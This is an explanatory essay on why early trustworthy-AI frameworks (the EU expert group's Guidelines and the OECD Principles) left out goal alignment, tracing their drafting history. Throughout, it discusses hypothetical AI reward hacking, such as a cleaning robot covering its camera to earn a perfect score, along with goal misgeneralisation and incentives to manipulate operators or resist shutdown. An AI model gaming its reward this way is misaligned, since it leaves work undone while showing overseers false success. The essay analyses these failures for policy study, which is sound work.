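# Why early trustworthy AI frameworks left out goal alignment

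## Trustworthy AI frameworks and the idea of goal alignment

A trustworthy AI framework is a document that lists the properties an AI system, and the people behind it, should have to deserve trust. Governments and international bodies commissioned many of these around 2018. Each sets out named requirements or principles under headings such as privacy, fairness, transparency, robustness and human oversight. Two of the most influential lists came from a European expert group and from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Neither has a heading for goal alignment, the property of pursuing the goals that people intend, although researchers had been writing about it for several years by then.

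The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission set up in June 2018, wrote the European list. Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its 52 members had to produce ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments and EU institutions. The Commission explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines, so Smuha thinks critics were wrong to blame the group for their lack of legal force. The Commission also wanted something more practical than existing statements of principle, so the group had to work out what a developer should do to respect human autonomy, for example, or to make a system transparent. It had nine months to do this, and its rules called for adoption by consensus.

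The Expert Group published a draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the Guidelines) on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, endorsed the group's seven requirements and noted that the Guidelines create no new legal obligations.

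The OECD followed nearly the same timetable. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to convene more than 50 experts, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Their work led to the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2019), which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The OECD (2019) announced that day that all 36 member countries had signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI, known as the OECD Principles. It has no legal force either, but the OECD treats a Recommendation as a political commitment and expects adhering countries to do their best to follow it.

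Lengthening a non-binding text has few legal consequences, but the Expert Group needed 52 people to agree on each additional entry.

### The robot that covers its camera

Suppose an engineer wants a robot that keeps an office clean. She trains it by reinforcement learning, a method in which the system tries out actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that scored highly. She has no instrument that measures cleanliness, so she gives the robot full reward whenever its camera shows no dirt. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning the floor, but covering the camera is faster. If it happens to cover the camera during training, training will reinforce that behaviour. The example follows *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a fictional office robot earns reward for an environment free of messes.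 That robot might disable its vision, cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who could point out new messes.

The robot's camera worked until the robot covered it, the training procedure worked, and the score is perfect, but the engineer's rule does not match what she meant. Her rule is a misspecified objective, which is a goal or reward written wrongly, so that a system can satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted. Goal alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals its designers, users or society intend, and this robot lacks it.

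A small example in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) makes the distance exact. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room carries a reward, and a plan is worth the sum of the rooms it covers. Say the true rewards, which reflect what the household wants, are 1 for every room, while the proxy, the reward the designer actually wrote, pays 1 for the attic and nothing for the other two. On the proxy, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen by 1 to 0. In truth it loses by 1 to 2. Such a pair of rewards is "hackable". In this house the test is whether one can find some set of rooms *S*₁ and another set *S*₂ whose order under the true reward is strictly reversed under the proxy:

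*J*true(*S*₁) > *J*true(*S*₂) and *J*proxy(*S*₁) < *J*proxy(*S*₂)

where *J* is the total reward for a set. A much less crude proxy can meet that condition. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy simply counts clean rooms, the robot will rank the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). Counting clean rooms is a sensible rule, and most people would sign off on it.

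The engineer can forbid the robot to cover its camera. Amodei and colleagues explain why such fixes are not enough, using a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but a room holds many things that a robot might wreck, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Having people judge the results, instead of using a formula, removes the most obvious mistakes but not the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes language models whose text scored very highly on a reward function learned from human feedback but badly with human raters. By 2026 this is a routine engineering problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction to the field, lists a language model that produces long explanations because its reward model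 associates length with quality. The drafters of 2018 had less of this evidence, though the office robot example had been published two years earlier.

Goal alignment also takes more than writing the goal down correctly. A system can train on a faultless reward and still end up pursuing something else, because training covers only some situations. Suppose the engineer rewards the robot for floors that are truly clean, but every dirty floor in the training offices has a carpet. "Vacuum the carpets" and "clean what is dirty" then earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. In a building with wooden floors, the robot may vacuum spotless rugs and leave the dirt where it is. Amodei and colleagues treat failures of this broad kind as faults in the learning process, separate from wrong objectives. Their example is a robot that learned its methods in an office and becomes dangerous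 on a factory floor.

Goal alignment also raises the question of whose goals should count. An office manager may want bare desks by seven in the morning, while the staff may want their papers left alone. Better rewards and better training do not settle that dispute, which is ethical and political. The frameworks have most to offer on this question. The Expert Group started from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the OECD from the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, so both gave a fairly substantial answer about whose goals and which values should count. But neither list includes a named requirement to check whether a system's written goal captures the intended one, or whether the trained system pursues it.

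A trace of goal alignment appears in the "human oversight" part of the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), where one sentence says that systems should "behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". This is close to a research problem that Amodei and colleagues had set out. So the idea was partly present, but it had no heading of its own and therefore none of the guidance and questions that a heading brings.

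### The Expert Group's own cleaning robot

Along with the draft Guidelines, the Expert Group published a short paper, *A definition of AI* (AI HLEG, 2018), whose running example is a floor-cleaning machine with a camera. The camera takes a picture, a reasoning module decides whether the floor is dirty, and the system either starts a vacuum cleaner or does nothing. The group focuses on the difficulty of perception, since the picture is only a string of zeros and ones and the machine may misread it. About a page later, the paper explains reinforcement learning, including the reward signal, with recommendation systems as the example. It therefore contains both ingredients of the camera problem, a machine that checks the floor through a camera and a reward signal, but the group did not connect them. One should not read too much into this, because the group warned readers that the paper was a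 crude oversimplification.

The same paper draws the distinction on which much of the later argument turns. Narrow AI is a system built for one or a few specific tasks, and the group classed all deployed systems as narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do; Smuha describes such machines as "currently non-existing". Among the abilities still missing on the way to general AI the group counted a machine's ability to define its own purpose. Current systems, it wrote, receive a goal from a human being and "do not define their own goals". The OECD built a similar assumption into its 2019 definition, under which an AI system works toward "a given set of human-defined objectives". (The phrase lasted until November 2023, when the OECD changed it to "explicit or implicit objectives".)

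The office robot is a counterexample to this view that a machine's goals become a worry only once the machine starts to choose them. The view puts the worry in the distant future along with AGI, but the robot is a narrow system that was given its goal by a human, and it still covers its camera. Amodei and colleagues had made the general point in 2016 that one can discuss accidents from wrong objectives without bringing in superintelligent machines, and that bringing them in tends to make the discussion less precise.

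### "Alignment" among researchers and in official prose

The word "alignment" had no single accepted definition, according to *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (Carroll, 2018), a literature survey dated one week before the draft Guidelines came out. Three people did the most to shape how the word was used.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the term "value alignment". He worried about the standard picture of AI as a machine that optimises whatever goal people give it, because people are bad at stating goals. With colleagues he proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a set-up in which a human and a machine work together toward the human's goals, which the machine has to infer. Carroll's survey recasts all the approaches it covers as versions of this set-up. Yet the Expert Group took its account of AI as the rational pursuit of a goal from the standard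 textbook, which Russell co-wrote.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom approached goal alignment through the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an agent's interests may differ from those of the employer. He distinguished the ordinary version, between an AI project's funders and its developers, from a new one between the developers and the system they build. He mostly used the term "control" and mostly discussed machines far more capable than people.

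Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, replaced "control" with "alignment" in 2017 after a colleague objected to the older word. His definition, published in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* on 7 April 2018, is narrower than Russell's: a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He repeated this definition on the podcast AXRP (2021). An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly concludes that its owner wants them is still aligned in this sense, since Christiano deliberately did not count such mistakes as misalignment. He also left aside the question of whose wishes ought to prevail. Anyone who consulted this literature in the summer of 2018 would thus have found that "alignment" had at least two meanings and a strong association with superintelligence.

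Official frameworks mostly used "alignment" in its everyday sense. Under the draft Guidelines, people should have a remedy when data practices are "no longer aligned" with their preferences, and identifying individuals can be "aligned with ethical principles" when the purpose is to detect fraud. Both phrases concern what organisations do with a system. The final Guidelines do ask that AI systems themselves show "alignment with ethical norms", but the Expert Group explained there that trustworthiness covers all the people and processes around a system as well as the software. The Commission likewise wanted Europe's values "fully integrated in the way AI develops", and the OECD addressed its duties mainly to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate systems. A firm could follow all of this in good faith and still ship the robot that covers its camera. The draft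 used "alignment" in the researchers' sense once, in a footnote about self-improving AGI, but the final text does not use it that way.

### What an explanation of the omission has to do

Every list leaves out nearly everything, so it is easy to find some reason why an item is missing. A useful explanation must give a reason that applied to goal alignment but did not apply equally to the entries that were included. Carroll found no agreed definition of alignment in 2018, but the Guidelines list societal and environmental well-being, and the OECD Principles open with inclusive growth, neither of which is more precisely defined. If vagueness kept goal alignment out, it should have kept those out as well.

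An explanation should also predict something that one can check against a document, a date or a list of names, and that could turn out otherwise. Six candidates meet that condition at least on paper:

1. The drafters had narrow AI in mind, with goals that looked simple and fixed, in which case goal alignment should enter official texts once general-purpose models spread.
2. They took their headings from data protection law, product safety law and medical ethics, so properties with an ancestor in those fields should be present and properties without one absent.
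3. They wanted requirements that an outside examiner can check, which implies that the listed properties had workable tests in 2019 and goal alignment did not.
4. They avoided risks that looked speculative, and other long-range concerns should therefore have dropped out of the drafts too.
5. The expert groups had few members who worked on the problem, and groups with a different make-up should have written different lists.
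6. Alignment researchers took little part in policy drafting before 2020, so the consultation files should hold few proposals from them.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the second and third are hard to separate because an old legal field comes with its old tests. The sample is also small, and because the two committees that left out goal alignment sat in the same months, they count as less than two independent cases. Separating the explanations therefore depends largely on texts from after 2022, when some of the listed conditions had changed and others had not.

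## What the frameworks of 2018 and 2019 required

Goal alignment requires checking whether the goal in a system's code matches the one people intended, and whether the trained system pursues it. Neither the Guidelines nor the OECD Principles includes either check. A firm that carefully followed their other provisions might still find some of these problems, since a safety rule can catch a robot with a bad goal even if the rule was not written with goals in mind.

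### The contents of the two lists

According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that presents the Guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The seven requirements turn that formula into things to do:

| Requirement | What the people responsible for a system should do |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Assess effects on fundamental rights, let users make informed choices, keep a person able to supervise and step in |
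| Technical robustness and safety | Resist attacks, prepare a fallback plan, make the system accurate, reliable and reproducible |
| Privacy and data governance | Protect personal data, control access to it, check its quality |
| Transparency | Document data and decisions, explain them, tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible, consult the people it affects |
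| Societal and environmental well-being | Limit energy use, consider effects on social life and democracy |
| Accountability | Allow audits, report and reduce harm, document trade-offs, offer redress |

The Guidelines end with an assessment list, a set of questions under each heading that firms can put to themselves.

The OECD Principles fit on about a page. The OECD wanted a standard "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time", and the wording is accordingly general:

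- **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** Stakeholders should pursue outcomes that benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequalities.
- **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and provide safeguards such as a capacity for human determination.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those whom it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
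- **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should "function appropriately" in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions. AI actors should keep records that allow later analysis and manage risks continuously.
- **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

The OECD then made five recommendations to governments, the first of which was to invest in research and development. This recommendation could naturally have included alignment research, but the OECD mentioned only "challenging technical issues" in general.

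The G20, which includes China, Russia and India, took up the OECD principles within weeks. Its statement of 9 June 2019 "supports" the five principles and "takes note" of the recommendations to governments (G20, 2019). *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (Agence Europe, 2019) reports that China had not signed the OECD text in May, so the G20 statement considerably widened the principles' reach. The statement adds no evidence about why drafters left out goal alignment, because the G20 ministers drew their principles from the OECD text and said so.

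### The robot against the seven requirements

Suppose the maker of the office robot that covers its camera works through the Guidelines in good faith before selling it.

Under technical robustness and safety, the Expert Group wanted systems to "reliably behave as intended". A cleaning robot that covers its camera and leaves the floor dirty fails that on any reading. But a firm will probably check the requirement part by part, and the robot does well on each part. Nobody is attacking it, so there is no security problem. A fallback plan starts when the system detects a problem, and this robot detects none. Accuracy in the Guidelines means making correct judgements, such as sorting information into the right categories, and the dirt detector is always right because a black picture contains no dirt. Reproducibility means behaving the same way under the same conditions, and the robot covers its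 camera on every run.

Reliability is a harder case, because a reliable system has to work properly in a range of situations. The Guidelines come closest to goal alignment in the matching part of the assessment list, which asks whether the firm has a strategy to monitor and test if the system is meeting its goals, purposes and intended applications. An engineer who monitors the reward can honestly answer yes, since the reward is perfect. The question only helps if she measures cleanliness in some other way, such as sending someone to look. The Guidelines' testing advice points in that direction, recommending several metrics and "red teams" that deliberately try to break the system. A red team that read the reward rule would probably soon identify the camera as a weakness.

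Human oversight also depends on what the human sees. Under the Guidelines, a person can intervene in every decision, monitor the system in operation, or decide when and whether to use it at all. The assessment list includes a question about a stop button, which would work on this robot. A supervisor in the office would see the dirt and press it, but one watching forty robots on a dashboard would see forty perfect scores and have no reason to.

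Transparency and accountability matter mostly after someone has complained. If a robot vacuum covers its camera to avoid seeing dirt, its logs will contain hours of black images, and an audit can cover its algorithms and design process, including the reward rule. But an accurate explanation of a single decision, such as that the robot did not vacuum because its camera showed no dirt, would help no one.

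The robot shows no bias, because it leaves everyone's office equally dirty. But the fairness requirement also advises firms to consult the people a system affects and to keep collecting their feedback after launch, and the office staff would report the problem on the first morning. The robot protects privacy better than one with an uncovered camera, since it records nobody, although a check on data quality might reveal the black images. It also does well on the environmental requirement, because it uses hardly any electricity.

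So the Guidelines would very likely catch this robot, through reliability testing, an on-site supervisor or an annoyed member of staff. All three depend on someone who can see the floor and knows what a clean one looks like. The robot from the previous section that learned to vacuum carpets instead of dirt is even easier to catch. The Guidelines call for tests in a range of situations, and a test in a building with wooden floors would expose it. The Guidelines therefore work better on goals that go wrong in training than on goals that a designer wrote down wrongly.

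Misaligned goals are harder to notice when nobody can see the failure directly. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, gives a familiar example in GCRI (2022), its comments to the White House science office. Recommendation algorithms on media websites can raise user engagement by promoting politically extremist content. The firm monitors engagement, which rises as users keep clicking, so nothing looks wrong. The Guidelines partly cover this case, since societal well-being includes effects on democracy. But under that heading extremism is a side effect on society, which a firm would naturally address with a filter. Checking the goal would lead the firm to ask whether engagement was the right thing to reward.

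The phrase "behave as intended" partly covers goal alignment. An imaginative examiner could have taken it as a reason to examine the reward rule, and could have read "function appropriately" in the OECD Principles the same way, though with less guidance. But conventional testing compares a product with its specification, and in a system that learns from a reward, the reward is a large part of the specification. If the reward rule is mistaken, tests that a firm derives from it will repeat the mistake. A requirement aimed at goals would have required examiners to question the rule itself. The final Guidelines contain no such requirement, although the draft of December 2018 had come somewhat closer to the subject.

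### Documents that named alignment or long-term risk

Other documents of the period were more explicit, and several were public before the Expert Group existed.

The US government's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* of October 2016 has a passage on long-term safety and value alignment. For future systems that rewrite their own software, it calls for research on architectures that check whether a system still behaves consistently with its designers' original goals, and on value learning, in which a system infers what its users want. GCRI quotes the plan as calling the design of value alignment into systems "an open research area". The passage concerned federal research spending and placed no duty on anyone who sold an AI system. In May 2019 the United States signed the OECD Principles, which do not mention value alignment.

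The fullest treatment came from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering body with more than 400,000 members. The first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, to which more than a hundred people contributed, came out in 2016, well over a year before the Expert Group's first meeting. One of its eight sections deals with AGI and superintelligence. Citing Amodei and colleagues, that section warns about systems with an "incorrectly or imprecisely specified objective function", including systems that have an incentive to take control of their own reward channel, as in the covered camera example.

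The IEEE section also makes recommendations that the Guidelines lack. Developers should make systems corrigible, meaning that operators can shut them down and modify them without the systems resisting. They should also make systems "safe by design", so that precautions such as monitors and tripwires would be unnecessary if everything went to plan. A system that has strong incentives to manipulate its operators but lacks the means does not qualify. The section treats monitors and tripwires as a last resort, which presumably would include the Guidelines' stop button. To argue for addressing safety early, it cites the C language, whose designers chose a compact way of storing text that later exposed software to buffer overflow attacks. A little thought about security at the start might have prevented decades of damage.

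A separate section, on building a community's norms into machines, lists third-party evaluation of value alignment as an open issue. The committee used "value alignment" to mean alignment with the norms of the people around a machine, which overlaps with goal alignment but is not the same. Still, it raised the possibility that an outsider could assess such a property.

The AGI section was still in the second version of December 2017, as the list of contents in Explore AI Ethics (2017) confirms, but it is not in the first full edition of 2019. According to the acknowledgements in that edition, IEEE left it out "for timing reasons", along with the sections on autonomous weapons and extended reality, and might publish all three after review. There is no strong reason to doubt this, since the delay of an uncontroversial subject like extended reality suggests an ordinary backlog, although disagreement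 could also have delayed the sections on weapons and superintelligence.

IEEE's general principles were meant for every system. In 2016 they dealt with human rights, responsibility, transparency and misuse. The 2019 version has eight principles, including a duty to provide evidence of a system's "effectiveness and fitness for purpose", a requirement the office robot would fail. Neither set includes goal alignment, although IEEE had a committee on the problem and had published its work twice in a specialist section.

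The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) did include goal alignment, or most of it. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, drew them up around a conference in California that January. Under one of the 23 principles, "Value Alignment", developers should design "highly autonomous" systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". It is listed under ethics and values, near personal privacy and shared prosperity, and not among the five principles on longer-term issues such as catastrophic risk and self-improving systems. The institute kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, so agreement on such wording was possible, at any rate among people who had chosen to attend a conference on beneficial AI. The limit to highly autonomous systems might well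 exclude an office-cleaning robot that follows a fixed reward rule.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019, three days after ministers adopted the OECD text. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed the result. Under one of the 15 principles, AI research and development should "conform to human values", and another calls for continuous work on the "controllability" of AI systems. A third encourages research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, an explicit concern with long-term risk that the OECD text lacks. The principle on human values resembles alignment but applies to the conduct of research and development, and the document does not distinguish the goal a system was given from the one its designers intended.

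### What the reviews counted

Comparisons of many AI guidelines help show whether the European and OECD lists were unusual. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, sorted the contents of 84 documents into eleven principles. They found transparency in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Neither alignment nor control is among the eleven. Hagendorff (2020), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 22 guidelines and found accountability, privacy and fairness in about 80% of them.

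In *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, Fjeld and colleagues (2020) grouped the principles in 36 documents under eight themes. They found "human control of technology" in 69% of the documents, compared with 100% for fairness and 97% for privacy. This theme includes a person's right to have a human review an automated decision, so the 69% is weak evidence of any interest in machines with wrong goals. About a third of the documents included a principle that developers should consider long-term effects, which is also a much broader idea than loss of control.

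In *Worldwide AI ethics*, which has the largest sample, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) sorted 200 documents into 17 principles, one of which they called "human-centeredness/alignment". They noted that documents often use this principle as a catch-all for whatever people value. "Alignment" usually had this everyday sense in Brussels too.

These counts do not show how many guidelines would catch the office robot, because the reviewers built their categories from the wording of the documents, and a phrase like "behave as intended" ends up under safety. The documents are also not all independent, since Fjeld and colleagues include both the OECD text and the G20's copy of it. But the reviews establish that the Expert Group and the OECD wrote fairly typical lists.

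Any explanation of the omission therefore has to account for an uneven record. Drafters everywhere were willing to require that systems work as intended. But they discussed wrong goals mainly when writing about future research or very capable machines, and left them out of the duties they set for sellers of current products. The idea was already available, since an engineering body and the US government had both published it by the end of 2016. A lack of specialists can't fully explain every case, because IEEE had them and still kept alignment out of its general principles.

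## The alignment passage cut from the European draft

The Expert Group knew about misaligned AI when it wrote the Guidelines. Its December 2018 draft had a footnote on the subject, which the group had removed by April 2019. Both versions are public, and the group's coordinator has described the argument that took place between the two, which makes this the best-documented case of drafters leaving alignment out.

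### Section 5.5 and its footnotes

The AI HLEG ended the first chapter of the draft with five "critical concerns". Four were about things that organisations could already do or were working on: identifying people without their consent, passing off AI systems as human, scoring citizens, and building lethal autonomous weapons. The last, section 5.5, was titled "Potential longer-term concerns". In a note above the list, the members admitted that they had not agreed on how far these areas raise concerns. In a second note, on section 5.5 alone, they called it "highly controversial" and asked the public for views.

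In a few lines, the group argued that all current AI is specific to one domain and needs trained people "to precisely specify its targets". Over a longer horizon, it saw dangers that are speculative by nature. These may be very improbable, but some could do very great harm, so the group thought it made sense to spend money on reducing the uncertainty about them. It gave three examples, each with a footnote. One was AI with subjective experience, which might create large amounts of suffering. Another was AI that makes moral judgements and acts on them, which would make it harder to hold humans responsible.

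The remaining example was an AGI that improves itself without supervision. According to footnote 20, such a system could build a more powerful successor, which could build another. In the process it "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that its goals stayed the same from one generation to the next. The group concluded that research in this area should meet safety conditions and follow the ethics of risk.

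Footnote 20 describes a machine that is given the right values and later loses them by rewriting itself, whereas the office robot that covers its camera had the wrong reward rule from the start. The group also stated that the worry "does not yet apply to current AI systems", and it exempted systems that gradually improve their internal models from experience, which presumably includes a robot that learns to clean. Even if footnote 20 had been kept, the robot's maker could have correctly concluded that it did not apply to the robot.

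### The paragraph that remained

The final Guidelines still have a paragraph on potential longer-term concerns, but the group moved it, along with the other four concerns, from the first chapter to a closing section of examples after the assessment list. The group kept the opening sentence almost word for word, including its reference to engineers who precisely specify a system's targets. In describing long-term concerns, it changed "identified" in the December draft to "hypothesized" in the April version. It also replaced the call to invest resources with a call for regular assessments.

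The group also cut the three explanatory footnotes. In their place, footnote 76 lists AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) as examples of what some people would consider long-term concerns. The group added that none of them currently exists and that "many others believe these to be unrealistic".

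When the group cut footnote 20, the draft lost its only mention of alignment in the researchers' sense. But the sentence the group kept may have been the more unfortunate choice for goal alignment, because it treats specifying targets as something that trained people do precisely. The engineer in the camera example is well trained and her target is precise, but it is the wrong target.

### Other sentences that came near goal alignment

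Several sentences elsewhere in the draft came close to discussing alignment without using the word. Most of them concerned present-day systems, and in that respect they matter more than footnote 20.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Systems should behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser | Gone; weaker human oversight still calls for more testing |
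| Instructions | People may request evidence of the instructions behind an AI decision | Gone; organisations should be open about a system's purpose |
| Assistants | Systems that help a user should promote the user's own preferences | Shortened to a general principle of user autonomy |
| Safety | A system should do what it is supposed to do without causing harm | Kept, with more safety measures for more capable systems |
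| System design | Ethical goals enter when the system perceives its surroundings | Expanded to cover perceiving, planning and acting |
| Testing | Firms should monitor whether a product meets its goals | Kept almost unchanged |

The sentence on feedback describes a real difficulty. A supervisor might inspect the floor after every run while an office robot is in training, but only once a month after the sale. If the robot keeps learning, it has to rely on the signals it still receives, mostly from its own camera. The draft gives no advice on handling this. The sentence stands alone at the end of a paragraph about autonomy, where it could easily have been lost in a rewrite. Nothing in Smuha's account suggests that anyone objected to it.

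Cutting the sentence on instructions was arguably the bigger loss. Under the draft's principle of explicability, people "may request" evidence of the "baseline parameters and instructions" that an organisation gave a system, including what discovery or prediction the system was meant to produce. Office staff could have used this to find out what the robot's reward was, and someone would probably have noticed the problem with the camera. The draft did not oblige anyone to answer such a request, but this was the closest the group came to letting outsiders check a written goal, and it had nothing to do with AGI. The final wording only requires the maker to be open about the robot's purpose, which it could do truthfully by saying that the robot is meant to clean floors.

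The revision added material as well as cutting it. The draft described a system as a cycle of sensing its surroundings, planning and acting, and the group originally wanted to introduce ethical goals at the sensing stage. In the final version, a system should also consider only plans that meet the requirements and act only within them. An engineer following this rule would try to exclude the plan of covering the camera, but she would first have to think of it, which is the difficulty Amodei and colleagues had pointed out with the vase. The rule limits how a system may pursue its goal but does not change the goal.

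The group did describe one case of a system pursuing the wrong purpose. In the draft's passage on security, they wrote that hacking can make a system "purposefully follow a different course of action than its original purpose". The drafters could evidently imagine this as a present danger when an attacker was the cause, but they did not extend the idea to systems that nobody had attacked.

### The consultation and the nine meetings

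The consultation opened on 18 December, when the draft was published, and was originally due to close on 18 January. The European Commission's *Meeting on the draft ethics guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report of a discussion with churches and humanist associations on 9 January, still gives that deadline. The consultation eventually closed on 1 February, with more than 500 comments. The Commission published the comments whose writers consented, and the Expert Group released the final text together with a summary of how it had dealt with the comments.

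According to Smuha, many of the comments agreed with one another. People wanted the chapters to fit together better, asked what to do when two principles conflict, and thought the Guidelines should apply to all AI used in Europe, not only AI made there. Many complained that the draft blurred the difference between ethics and law, and the group set up a small legal task force to review the text. The group could act on comments like these, but the comments on AGI and artificial moral agents contradicted each other, which Smuha calls the "most blatant" case of disagreement. The note on section 5.5 had asked the public for views, but the public was divided in much the same way as the group, so the responses did not help the members decide.

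The discussion on 9 January gives a small sample of what else concerned people. Participants asked about military research, the draft's individualistic picture of human beings, enforcement and the environmental impact of AI. The Commission's report records nothing on long-term concerns. The draft mentioned the environment under the principles of doing good and doing no harm, but among its ten requirements only in a clause about safety. In the final text, the environment is part of the name of one of the seven requirements. So the group could move a subject into a heading within a few months, whether or not the comments were the reason, but it did not do this with anything in section 5.5.

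The members had little time. Smuha lists nine meetings between June 2018 and March 2019, totaling thirteen days, with one held during the consultation and three after it closed. The group had planned to work through the assessment list for four uses of AI (medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police) but gave this up because of the deadline. However, haste doesn't explain why section 5.5 was cut. According to Smuha, the members argued about AGI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of the last meeting, on 19 March. Most of them accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they could not agree whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks.

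### What consensus did to a disputed passage

The group had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but all 52 signed. Consensus applied to the document as a whole. According to the first page of the Guidelines, not every member necessarily agrees with every sentence.

These rules protect a minority on either side in principle, but they probably favoured the people who wanted section 5.5 out. A member who thinks a sentence about self-improving AGI makes the group look foolish has an obvious reason to withhold a signature. A member who would miss the sentence has to decide whether an absent footnote is worth breaking with an otherwise acceptable document, and the supporters of section 5.5 did sign.

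Consensus can't be the whole explanation, because it did not remove everything that members disputed. The note above the list of concerns also covered autonomous weapons and citizen scoring, and both stayed in. The group did, however, remove something much more prominent than a footnote when it cut beneficence, or doing good, the first of the draft's five ethical principles, leaving four. Smuha names beneficence next to AGI as one of the most controversial points, and adds that members' positions on these points often did not follow the interests they represented. Consensus therefore helps explain how determined opponents could get a passage removed, but not who they were or why they cared.

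### The reported threats to withdraw

The documents do not name anyone, so the only evidence for this part of the story is testimony, much of it from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. Klöver and Fanta interviewed him and other members for *No red lines*, an article that the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English. They report that Metzinger and others had written the long-term section, and that two members threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the document: Virginia Dignum, an AI ethicist at Umeå University, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford. Metzinger conceded to the journalists that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought it wrong to ignore them.

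Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely and left only a footnote, but a paragraph also remained. They quote the footnote as "some of us" believing in the long-term risks, which suggests a count of the members, but the group wrote only "some". The difference in wording may come from the article's translation from German.

There is a similar difficulty with the article's main subject, the "red lines". Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, had to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger told the journalists that industry representatives got the expressions "red lines" and "non-negotiable" struck from the document. Neither expression is in the December draft, so if they were removed, it was before the public saw any text. Some of the idea survived in the final Guidelines, which, in a passage Smuha quotes, treat certain fundamental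 rights as absolute and not subject to trade-offs.

None of this shows that the report of the threats is wrong. The article does not make clear who told the journalists about them, and it quotes neither Dignum nor Floridi. Metzinger had lost the argument, and Smuha, as coordinator, had some reason to present the process as orderly, so neither is a neutral witness. But their accounts fit together quite well. Both describe an unusually bitter fight over AGI, and two academics leading the opposition to a third is the kind of split Smuha means when she writes that opinions did not follow stakeholder groups.

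A threat by Floridi and Dignum to walk out would also have carried weight, because the draft took its five principles from AI4People, a project whose 2018 paper has Floridi as first author and Dignum among the co-authors.

### The charge of ethics washing

More broadly, Metzinger accuses companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they take part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent legislation. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and a compromise of which he is "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. He thinks "trustworthy AI" is a confused idea because only humans can be trustworthy, and that a company that behaves badly will do so more effectively with good, robust AI.

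The accusation may well be right about the red lines, where companies had products and contracts at stake. It is much less convincing about section 5.5, which called only for research and attention and placed no duty on anyone who sold an AI system. Companies may have disliked the association with dangerous machines, but the members named in the article as opponents of the section were academics. Klöver and Fanta also treat the two episodes separately, describing lobbyists at work on the red lines and fellow ethicists opposing section 5.5.

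Metzinger's complaint about bad companies with good AI also has little to do with goal alignment. A system aligned in the researchers' sense does what its owner wants, so it would make an untrustworthy company more effective. Even the strongest defender of the long-term section did not ask for a requirement that the office robot would have failed.

### A concern and never a requirement

The group had also encountered the idea of alignment through AI4People, which built its framework on a review of six earlier sets of principles. The AI HLEG listed these sets in a footnote, and one of them, the Asilomar set, included a principle called "Value Alignment". AI4People condensed the six sets into five principles, which the draft adopted, but none of the five names alignment. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the European case, because the group had the concept in both its source material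 and its own draft, and it removed the one passage that named it.

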